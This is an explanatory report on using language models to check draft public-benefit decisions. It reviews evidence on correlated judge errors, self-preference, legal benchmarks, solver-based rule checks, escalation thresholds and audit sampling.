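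The 96% figure should be interpreted with care because many of the "errors" are debatable. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items that had divided the raters. The models may share a sensible reading of the criterion that the average human rating doesn't reflect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous. The only exception to the pattern was on learners' essays, where the language models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than would be expected if their errors were independent. Even there, all 36 of their verdicts were wrong in the same direction as the Decider's, and many were further from the human label.

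The study cannot establish why judges of such different design make the same mistakes. Shared training material may be one reason. The Decider is an adapted version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and an OpenAI model closely related to Luna labelled some of the Decider's training examples.

### Models that check their own work

The cheapest way to add a reviewer is to call the first model again with different instructions. Researchers have often reported that models prefer their own output, but this is hard to establish because a model that gives its own answers the highest marks may simply have written the best answers, as *Play Favorites* (2025) points out. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's marks for its own answers with trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers.

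Self-preference also varies a great deal between models. In *UDA* (2025), which compared how judges marked answers in the Arena Hard benchmark, the bias ranged from +90% to −38%, so some models underrated their own work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found some self-preference in all of them. It also found signs of bias towards related models, with the judge favouring the other model in nine of 12 pairings of different models based on Qwen.

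An agency needs to know whether a model will accept its own mistakes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with questions about medical images. Six small open models checked their own answers and accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. After allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six accepted their own errors more readily than the other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepts half of the other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means that it accepts about 70% of comparable errors of its own, and 8.53 means about 90%.

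When Jin and colleagues hid answers known to be wrong and asked the model to solve the problems again, it made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. An agency that has its first model decide each claim twice and compares the results may therefore learn very little when they agree.

Stronger models have the same problem, though self-preference explains only part of it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so something besides Gemini's preference for its own work must have made those errors hard to spot. All three were best at catching errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. If an agency upgrades the model that produces its outputs, its reviewing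 model may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors.

A second call to the same model can still help if it does something the first call did not. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways, including a narrower task, a search of the sources for one claim, a fresh calculation, and checks that people wrote after seeing earlier failures. If Keller's agency told its reviewer to search every file for a doctor's forecast of how long the condition will last, the same model that wrote the refusal might well find the specialist's letter.

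### Whether changing supplier helps

The best evidence for using a different model as the reviewer comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to graduate-level science, and had each model check its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. They measured the gain from a reviewer as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If 60% of all answers are right and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

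Gains were largest when a model checked answers from another family and smallest when it checked its own. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled the ones it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at improving their own answers and better at improving those of other families. One likely reason is that models trained this way already check themselves as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of outputs from DeepSeek models.

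Reviewers also helped more with mathematics and logic than with questions that depend on factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. For example, a reviewer can easily check the number of months since Keller's injury, but recognizing that future months count takes factual knowledge unless the agency supplies the rule.

Other experiments found much less benefit from using a second model from a different family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how well 15 open models from five families judged whether fixed statements were true. To compare families, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But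 the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for cross-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of probe, it was higher for cross-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the particular pair mattered far more than whether both models came from the same family.

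*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from written answers. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a reviewer does when it checks a summary against a file. A hundred people had labelled each item. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39 if they came from different families and about 0.44 if they came from the same one. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

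The test closest to official work, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models' answers grouped by ability rather than by supplier. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.

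These results are compatible. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the reviewer read a solution that another model had written, and a reviewer from a different family than the writer is less likely to accept a solution merely because it resembles its own work. Gorbett, Kohli and Manrique and their colleagues had models answer the same questions separately, so no model could favour its own writing. Their shared mistakes came from lacking the same knowledge or misreading questions in the same way, and changing supplier does much less to prevent those. An agency therefore has good reason not to let a model check its own work, but little reason to treat agreement between two suppliers' models as independent confirmation.

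The benefit may also depend on how accurate the models are. The probes that Gorbett and colleagues compared were wrong on roughly a fifth of false statements, so even unrelated pairs would often have been wrong together by chance. For two models that are each wrong on 5% of claims, most of the shared errors come from correlation. Under the formula for joint errors, lowering the correlation (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce shared errors by nearly a quarter, from about 1,960 to 1,485 in 100,000 claims. It is unknown whether the correlations would be the same for such accurate models. When the researchers compared only models of similar size, the difference between families was no longer statistically clear.

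### From benchmark questions to case files

Faulty answer keys can make models look more alike than they are. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to share an error. One of the hardest Colombian questions contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and others depended on a government resolution that none of the models had received. In the panels that Rao and Callison-Burch used, nearly half of the labels for learners' essays fell halfway between two levels, so the correct answer depended on how the researchers rounded.

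This kind of noise does not explain all of the overlap. When Kohli looked only at items on which at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 on simple statements, such as comparisons of two numbers, whose labels contain almost no mistakes.

Casework could also produce more shared errors than benchmarks do. Most of these tests gave the models a short, complete question, and the longest text in the scaled panels of Rao and Callison-Burch had 1,114 words. Keller's file is ninety pages long, and two models may overlook the same letter in it for reasons that tests with short questions would not reveal.

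An agency can measure the correlation between two models' errors on its own claims if the sample contains enough errors. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 items, on which each judge made roughly 65 errors. If an agency's models are wrong on only 5% of claims, it would need about 1,300 claims with verified answers to get as many errors. DWP's annual random sample of 13,043 claims would be more than enough, but a pilot that checks a few dozen files by hand would provide almost no evidence of whether the two models fail together.

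## Tests of models on legal and benefits questions

A model that reviews Keller's refusal has to find the twelve-month rule, read it correctly and apply it to the facts in her file. Most tests of models on law and benefits measure only whether a model answers a question correctly without a draft to review. The scores are still useful, because a model that gets a rule wrong will catch a draft's misreading of it only by luck.

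### Unemployment law in fifty states

Every year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws and publish the results as 200 pages of tables. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used those tables as the ground truth for 1,647 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The Stanford team tested three tools that search the statutes and then answer with a language model. Two are commercial products, from Westlaw and LexisNexis. The third, STARA, is a research system that some of the team helped build.

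| Tool | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing provisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A reviewer that worked like Lexis+ AI would often approve a wrongful refusal because it had not found the exception that helped the claimant. Westlaw AI had the opposite problem. When asked whether a state may recover overpaid food assistance from unemployment benefits, it wrongly answered yes for 20 states, in some cases because it mistook a rule about child support for one about food assistance. It accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to leave out most of the context they gave the other tools.

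The lawyers had made mistakes too. STARA answered yes to 181 questions where the tables implied no, and the team read the statutes and found that STARA was right about 135 of them. For example, the tables listed financial hardship as California's only ground for letting people keep an overpayment. The state's code also allows it when the claimant was not at fault and recovery would be unfair, or when the employer induced the overpayment. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's score to 92%.

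Rechecking would also have raised the commercial tools' scores somewhat, but the team fully rechecked only STARA's errors. On three sample questions, 7 of STARA's 9 disputed yes answers were correct, compared with 3 of 8 from Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 from Westlaw AI.

Some of STARA's remaining errors came from the test's design. Michigan's code still contains a benefit formula for claims from before October 2000, and the question did not specify whether expired rules count. STARA also searched only statutes, but in some states a regulation allows claimants to look for part-time work. A reviewing model given only the statute could likewise flag a correct award that depends on a regulation.

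### Answering a question and finding an error

The Stanford results can also be read as a test of error-finding, with STARA as the reviewer and the lawyers' tables as the draft. STARA disagreed with the tables on 250 questions: the 181 above and 69 where it missed a provision that the lawyers had listed. In 135 of these cases (54%), the tables were wrong, which is a good result for a check of experts' work. The share of all the tables' mistakes that STARA caught is unknown, because nobody systematically rechecked the questions on which STARA and the lawyers both answered no.

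An agency that tests a reviewer against its own past decisions will have the same problem. Whenever the past decision is wrong and the reviewer is right, the test counts the reviewer's answer as a false alarm. Somebody has to reread the disputed cases before the agency can trust the score.

STARA answered each question without seeing the lawyers' answer. If a reviewing model worked this way and the agency flagged each disagreement, the model would need to be very accurate. Suppose again that 5,000 of 100,000 drafts are wrong, that each claim is either granted or refused, and that the two models' errors are independent. A reviewing model that decides 92% of claims correctly catches 4,600 of the wrong drafts and raises 7,600 false alarms. One that decides 77% correctly catches 3,850 and raises 21,850 false alarms, so only 15% of the flagged drafts are wrong.

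A reviewer with a narrower task might do better than its score on whole questions suggests. It does not have to decide the claim to notice that Keller's draft omits the specialist's letter. Measuring that skill requires drafts with known errors, like those planted in the clinical study. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) partly meets this requirement by using 50 contested food-assistance decisions from California to study a checker built on a rule solver.

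### Food assistance and Medicaid

Several groups have tested models on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. Its rules vary by state and changed substantially in 2025. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* also covers Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2024 its researchers asked GPT-4o and the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini about policies in seven states. Two people who were not experts in those policies scored the answers.

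The answers were mostly relevant, with average scores of 80% to 100% depending on the topic, but completeness averaged only 40% to 62%. Completeness was lowest when the question asked for all of a programme's eligibility conditions at once. Keller's draft is similarly incomplete.

Newer models have replaced all of those, as well as GPT-4.1 Mini. Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a pilot in which GPT-4.1 Mini scored about 40% on 30 SNAP questions with no policy documents to consult.

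The most recent scores come from Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a set of 459 SNAP scenarios with marking criteria that SNAP policy experts validated. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score of the 50 models listed, 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9%. The best score in June, on the benchmark's first version, was 71.7%. Newer models do not always score higher. For example, GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, below the older GPT 5.5 at 60.9%.

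In June Vals AI also used 230 of the scenarios to test how much web search and follow-up questions help models answer. The average score was 28.2% when models had to answer immediately from memory. Web search raised it to 32.7%, and letting the model ask a simulated claimant follow-up questions raised it to 52.7%. With both, the average was 58.4%. A reviewing model usually cannot question the claimant. The case file supplies some of the facts a conversation would bring out, but the reviewer needs a way to report missing facts instead of guessing.

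Models did worst where the answer depended on a local office's procedures, on recent changes to immigrants' eligibility, or on several rules at once. Weak models struggled more than strong ones, but at largely the same stages of the benefits process, which fits the evidence that different models share their errors.

In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models in Dutch for the City of Amsterdam. They scored whether a model answers correctly (factuality) separately from whether it acknowledges what it does not know (honesty). Models that did well on factuality did not necessarily do well on honesty. An agency that expects its reviewing model to escalate doubtful cases should therefore test it on cases that nobody could decide from the file.

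### What caseworkers do with a model's answer

A person can still make the wrong decision after seeing a correct answer from a model. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote 770 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, with help from auditors who had worked in state quality control. Two of these auditors confirmed each answer. A chatbot that the company Nava had built for caseworkers got 85% of the questions right.

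The researchers then gave 45 of the questions to each of 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. The 31 who worked alone averaged 49%. The other 94 saw a suggested answer with every question, and the researchers had fixed in advance how many were right. When at least 96% of the suggestions were right, caseworkers scored 27 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. When 53% to 73% were right, they scored 8 points higher. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds.

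On the hardest questions, caseworkers who were shown only correct suggestions got 65% right, compared with 22% for those working alone. They still answered about a third of these questions wrong despite having seen the right answer. If officials responded to a reviewer's flags in the same way, many of the hard errors it caught would go uncorrected. The comparison is rough, because these caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide claims, and 37% of them failed an attention check.

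### Grading reports on sentencing statistics

Reviewers of some official documents have to judge whether an interpretation of numbers is sound. California's Racial Justice Act lets defendants challenge a sentence with statistical evidence of racial disparity. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes a platform that calculates the statistics with conventional software and uses GPT-5-mini to explain them in a report for lawyers.

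In one example, the odds ratio for drug crimes, comparing Black with white prisoners, was 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 2.38). A ratio of 1 means no disparity. The interval includes values well below and well above 1, so the data do not establish a disparity in either direction, and the report has to include a warning about this for the lawyer.

People with at least advanced undergraduate training in statistics graded 30 of the reports on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5-mini graded the same reports 15 times each with the same criteria. The people's grades averaged 0.76 and the model's 0.71. Both gave their lowest grades for explaining what small or unbalanced samples mean for the result. On this criterion, people gave 0.61 and the model 0.49 for two of the three statistical methods. The largest gap was on whether the reports explained the limits of the data, which people graded at 0.94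 and the model at 0.75.

GPT-5-mini was therefore no more lenient than people overall, even though it was grading its own writing. But despite the similar averages, GPT-5-mini and the people may have found fault with different reports. If the people gave one report 0.9 and another 0.5, and GPT-5-mini gave them the reverse, the averages would be identical, so an agency would need to compare the grades report by report. The study also included no reports by statisticians, so it cannot show whether theirs or the model's would have served a lawyer better.

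### When a second run gives a different verdict

GPT-5-mini's grades for a single report also varied from run to run, most of all on how well the report reconciled results from different statistical methods. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) found much greater instability when models ranked homeless households by need. The study used questionnaires from St. Louis that covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Two small models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, repeatedly chose which of two households should get the more intensive help, and an algorithm turned the choices into a ranking.

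The researchers ran the whole procedure twice for each model and group and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.25 for Llama and from 0.03 to 0.48 for DeepSeek. Some of the difference between runs may come from the method, since each run compared only about 40% of the possible pairs.

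The rankings also bore almost no relation to the city's official vulnerability scores. Critics consider those scores biased and too simple, so the mismatch alone does not prove the models wrong. The changes between runs are stronger evidence of error, because when a family is near the top of one list and near the bottom of the other, at least one of the lists is wrong about it.

Eight other models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged ten pairs of households ten times each. Each model mostly made the same choice when it saw the same pair again, but the models sometimes disagreed with one another. When they saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always gave the longer-term housing to the household at higher risk, while the other seven favoured the one at lower risk. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones. The larger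 models also received short tables, while the small ones received long questionnaires, so the easier material may partly explain the larger models' consistency.

A model can also contradict itself within a single run, by preferring household A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a coefficient of consistency, ζ. If r is the share of all groups of three that form such a circle, then for large numbers of households

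ζ ≈ 1 − 4r.

A judge that flips a coin produces a circle in a quarter of all groups of three, so its ζ is 0. If only 5% of the groups are circular, ζ is about 0.8. The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the St. Louis data and on records of emergency patients. On all four datasets, Llama contradicted itself least, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. An agency therefore has to test for both problems. Neither test detects a consistent bias, so a reviewer that always passed refusals like Keller's would look perfectly reliable on both.

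Running a reviewing model a second time helps only if it doesn't miss the same wrong drafts each time. If a model catches 80% of wrong drafts in a single run, it may catch the same 80% every time, and a second run adds nothing. Or it may have an 80% chance of catching each wrong draft, in which case two independent runs catch 96% between them. Running the model twice on drafts with known errors shows which case applies, because the results never differ in the first case and differ on 32% of the drafts in the second.

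If verdicts vary, the agency has to choose a rule for combining them. The figures below assume that the runs are independent and that each has a 60% chance of flagging Keller's draft and a 5% chance of flagging a correct draft.

| Rule for flagging | Keller's draft flagged | Correct draft flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 60% | 5% |
| Any of three runs | 94% | 14% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 0.7% |
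| All three | 22% | 0.01% |

Without a fixed rule, an official in a hurry could rerun the check on a flagged draft until it passed. Keller's draft would pass at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. The agency can prevent this by setting the number of runs in advance and recording every verdict.

Small changes in how an agency submits cases can also alter verdicts. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. If an agency tests its reviewer on single files but then sends it batches, the reviewer may perform differently than it did in the test.

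### What a public-sector benchmark should measure

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that existing tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, are a poor guide for government. Based on research on public administration, they say a benchmark should use realistic public-sector tasks, link them into a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and report both cost and fairness between groups of people.

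The process criterion matters because a summary that omits something, such as the specialist's letter, can lead to a wrong draft. A test that starts with a correct summary would not reveal this kind of error.

None of the more than 1,300 benchmark papers met every criterion. Of these papers, 20.7% reported cost figures, 1.9% reported fairness figures, and only one reported both. A language model labelled the papers, using instructions that the researchers had refined against 54 papers they labelled themselves. They consider the conclusion safe because the model was generally more likely than people to decide that a paper met a criterion. That was true of realism and process, but the model recognised fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than people did (15% compared with 24%), so it may have missed some. The survey also searched only for agent benchmarks, and an agency can test a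 reviewer by combining several narrower tests.

The SNAP scores illustrate the case for reporting cost. On the Vals AI list, Claude Opus 5 cost $3.95 per test and MiMo V2.6 Pro, which scored 68.9%, cost $0.08. At those prices, 100,000 checks would cost $395,000 with Claude Opus 5 and $8,000 with MiMo V2.6 Pro. Whether Claude Opus 5's eight-percentage-point lead in accuracy is worth the difference depends on how many wrongful refusals it would prevent, which an overall score on SNAP questions does not measure.

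## Designs proposed for a more reliable second check

An agency that wants to prevent more wrongful refusals can pay for a better reviewing model or change how the check works. For example, it can use conventional software for part of the check, or calculate in advance which verdicts a person has to confirm.

### Translating the law into rules that software can test

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which draws mostly on legal and commercial document review, argues that a model judge needs deterministic checks beside it, meaning conventional software that returns the same result whenever it gets the same input. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a check for CalFresh, as California calls its version of SNAP. When a county grants, cuts or refuses CalFresh benefits, it must send the applicant an explanation.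 The system tests whether that explanation complies with the regulations, in four steps:

1. Software extracts legal terms from the regulations, such as "gross income" and "household size", and merges near-duplicates into a fixed vocabulary.
2. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates each provision into a formal rule that uses only this vocabulary. The system stores the rule with its citation.
3. The same model translates the county's explanation into the same notation, and the system adds the decision and the facts of the case.
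4. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together, tests the result. If the statements conflict, the solver returns a small set of them that cannot all hold, which points to the provisions involved.

In one case, San Diego County ended the benefits of a man living alone because his income was too high. His $728.11 in monthly earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits came to $2,678.41, above the $2,082 limit the researchers set. Under the encoded rule, an applicant whose gross income exceeds the limit is not eligible, so the solver accepted the explanation. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the right provision.

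They treated 50 contested decisions in this way, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The solver gave the expected result in about 98% of the 100 tests, and all its errors concerned student status. It was less accurate at identifying the provisions at issue, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly named provisions.

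This was an easy test. A letter that approves benefits because the applicant's income is too high contradicts itself, and a reader could notice that without knowing any law. None of the planted errors was like the one in Keller's refusal, where the reason is consistent with the outcome but rests on a misreading of the statute.

Her twelve-month condition makes a small example. An agency could encode it as

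condition met ⇔ (months past ≥ 12) or (total months expected ≥ 12).

The refusal claims that the condition is not met. Whether the solver objects depends on what the language model has given it:

| Rule as encoded | Facts taken from the file | Solver's result for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Past or expected months count | 7 past, 24 expected | Contradiction |
| Past or expected months count | 7 past | Consistent |
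| Only past months count | 7 past, 24 expected | Consistent |

In the second row, the language model has overlooked the specialist's letter. The solver only checks whether some expected duration would make the refusal lawful, and eight months would. The agency could prevent this by requiring a value for every term in a rule, so that a missing forecast raises a flag. In the third row, the language model has misread the statute the same way the first model did, and the solver approves the refusal because it follows from the wrong rule.

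Somebody has to check the encoding because it can misstate the regulation, as the rules printed in the paper show. Under the regulation, a student needs an exemption to be eligible. The encoded rule is that every student has an exemption, with no mention of eligibility. A student without an exemption contradicts that rule whatever the county decides, so the solver would reject even a correct refusal.

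The income rule has gaps too. The San Diego hearing decision gives two monthly limits for a person living alone, $1,354 ordinarily and $2,082 for households that qualify under a looser test. The man's income was over both, but the result for somebody with $1,700 a month would depend on which limit the system used. The regulation also exempts households with an elderly or disabled member from the gross income test. The printed rule omits this exemption, so the solver could approve an unlawful refusal of a disabled applicant.

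A lawyer could compare every encoded rule with the regulation and repeat the work when the law changes. This requires far less reading than checking 100,000 drafts, but a mistake the lawyer misses affects every case under the rule. Giving the job to another language model would bring back the problem of correlated errors. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also accept that formal rules cannot fully capture discretion or vague standards, which are common in welfare law.

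Even a correct encoding does not guarantee fair results. Rystrøm and colleagues note that thousands of intersecting rules can be too much for a person to follow. In their example, a rule that refuses anyone who has been unemployed for more than six months looks neutral but may exclude women who took maternity leave.

### Panels of reviewers from different suppliers

A panel gives the same draft to several reviewing models and combines their verdicts. How much it can add depends on the correlation between their errors. Kohli converts that correlation into a number of "effective" votes:

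effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation. Nine independent reviewers would count as nine votes. Kohli's nine judges, with an average correlation of 0.39, counted as 2.2. The first five already supplied about 2.0, and at that correlation no panel, however large, could exceed 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items in the main test, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that nine judges of the same ability would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. In two further tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More complex ways of counting the votes barely helped, and even methods that used the correct answers to set the weights closed at most 11% of the gap.

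A panel did better in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops. Its 21 judge configurations together outperformed every individual judge, although they were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel. Both studies are consistent with the small gains that other researchers have measured from combining judges.

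A panel also protects an agency from relying solely on its worst reviewer when it has not tested them and cannot know which is best. Once the agency has a few hundred cases with verified answers, it can identify the best reviewer and may no longer need the others.

The agency also needs a rule for combining verdicts. In a case like Keller's, a majority vote, which Britain's transport department already uses, would pass the draft even if one of the three reviewers found the specialist's letter. The agency could instead send every disagreement to a person. In Kohli's main test, a person would have had to check 681 of 1,000 items, and the wrong unanimous verdicts would still have got through. Ordinary casework would probably produce fewer disagreements, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

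### Setting the point at which a person takes over

An agency can also escalate only the cases in which the reviewing model's confidence is low, but it is difficult to decide where to set the threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets it using cases that people have already labelled. In that study, judge models chose the better of two summaries or two chatbot answers, aiming to agree with the human majority.

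The procedure uses 500 labelled comparisons to set a confidence threshold for the judge's verdicts. It starts by accepting only the most confident verdicts, then lowers the threshold step by step. At each step it calculates an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people, allowing for chance variation in a small sample, and it stops before that limit exceeds the target. In use, if the judge's confidence is below the threshold, the case goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict and a person can decide.

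The allowance for luck matters a great deal. The target was 90% agreement on summaries. When the researchers chose GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the agreement rate they observed in the sample, the accepted verdicts met that target in only 47.5% of 1,000 trials. The full procedure, with a chain of three models, met it in 90.8%, but it reached a verdict on only 55.7% of the comparisons and left people to judge the rest.

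When Jung and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their judgments, the models overestimated how often people would agree with them. So the researchers showed the model sample judgments from five people, had it judge the new case five times, imitating a different person each time, and averaged the results. On one dataset, this cut GPT-4-turbo's average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 0.22 to 0.10. Developers have since replaced all the models in the study, but the procedure works with any model that produces a usable score.

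A judge can agree about which summary is better and still be wrong about a benefit claim. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adapts the method to factual questions and adds a second attempt. If the judge's confidence is too low, the system searches the web and the model judges again using the results. If confidence is still too low, the system gives no verdict. When the researchers allowed up to 20% of accepted verdicts to be wrong, one judge settled about 45% of general-knowledge questions without a search. An agency would need a much stricter limit, and its second attempt could search the statute or the whole case file instead of the web.

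How much work this leaves for people has a lower limit. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a share μ of outputs is wrong and the agency will accept a share α among those it releases, it must hold back at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. This assumes a perfect score that holds back only wrong outputs. If 5% of 100,000 drafts are wrong and the agency wants at most 1% of released drafts to be wrong, it has to hold back at least 4,041. Real reviewers hold back many correct drafts too. The strong reviewer from the earlier example flags 8,750 and still leaves 1.1% of the passed drafts wrong.

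If 95% of drafts are right, a reviewing model can meet an agency's target of 95% correct verdicts by passing every draft and catching no errors. A limit on the share of *passed* drafts that are wrong is more useful, provided that it is well below the first model's error rate and that refusals have a separate limit.

All such thresholds depend on new cases resembling the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested theirs on answers from chatbots not included in the labelled sample, and it still met the target in over 90% of trials. Kotte tested larger changes by applying thresholds set on one dataset to another, on tasks where the model's error rate exceeded the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A change in benefit rules or a new version of the first model could also cause a threshold to miss its target, and the agency would need to label new cases to find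 out.

The guarantee also applies only to the average across cases. If a reviewing model misapplies the twelve-month rule with high confidence, Keller's refusal stays above the threshold and nobody checks it, even if the agency meets its overall target.

### Alarms that need no answer key

An agency can detect some failures in its reviewing models without labelled cases, which are expensive. Suppose two models check the same 100 drafts for errors, and the agency requires each to be right on at least 90. If they disagree on 24 drafts, one of them must be wrong about each of those, because a draft either contains an error or does not. Together they have made at least 24 mistakes, while two models that met the requirement would have made at most 20. The agency can therefore conclude, without anyone reading the drafts, that at least one model falls short.

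Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extends this reasoning to verdicts with three options and sets a minimum accuracy for each option. The method checks, for every possible number of correct answers of each kind, whether both judges could meet the minimum. If no combination allows it, the alarm goes off. In principle it never goes off by mistake, because it relies on logic rather than an estimate.

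The paper's own example shows that the calculation still needs checking. GPT-4 and a group of human graders each judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. The published counts allow both to have been right more than half the time on every option, although Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that this was impossible. A correctly calculated alarm would therefore not have gone off. For instance, if the first answer was better in 4 pairs and the second in 16, with 5 ties, GPT-4 could have been right on 75% of the first group, 63% of the second and 100% of the ties, and the human graders on 100%, 100% and 60%.

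In the paper's comparison with a separate panel of experts, each grader did badly on one option. GPT-4 recognised only one of the four pairs in which the first answer was better, and the human graders recognised only one of the seven ties. A valid alarm can therefore miss serious faults like these.

The alarm also does not show which judge is at fault, and it never goes off when both judges make the same mistake, such as passing Keller's refusal. It can be an easy way to detect that one judge has deteriorated after an update, but when it does not go off, that is not evidence that either judge is accurate.

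### Random audits of the drafts that passed

To learn how many errors get past the reviewing model, staff have to re-examine a random sample of the drafts it passed. If a share p of those drafts is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones contain no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If staff check 300 passed drafts and find no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate among passed drafts is below about 1%, because at a 1% error rate the chance of finding no errors would be only about 4.9%. The upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 drafts without an error.

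An audit that finds a few errors is still useful, but the limit it sets on the error rate is higher. With the exact method that Badshah and colleagues use for their thresholds, the limit is about 1.6% after one error in 300 and 2.6% after three. Even when a sample contains no errors, many could remain among the drafts that weren't sampled. The strong reviewer passes 91,250 drafts a year, so an error rate of 1% would mean more than 900 wrong decisions.

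It may seem more efficient for staff to examine only the flagged drafts, since those are the likeliest to be wrong. But flagged drafts contain no information about misses. Consider two agencies that each produce 100,000 drafts:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong drafts flagged | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Correct drafts flagged | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Wrong drafts passed | 1,000 | 16,000 |
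| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Errors expected in a random 300 passed drafts | 3 | 53 |

Staff who examined every flag would find that 46% were right at both agencies, and might reasonably be pleased with the reviewing model. If they also checked a sample of 300 passed drafts, they would see the difference between the agencies within weeks.

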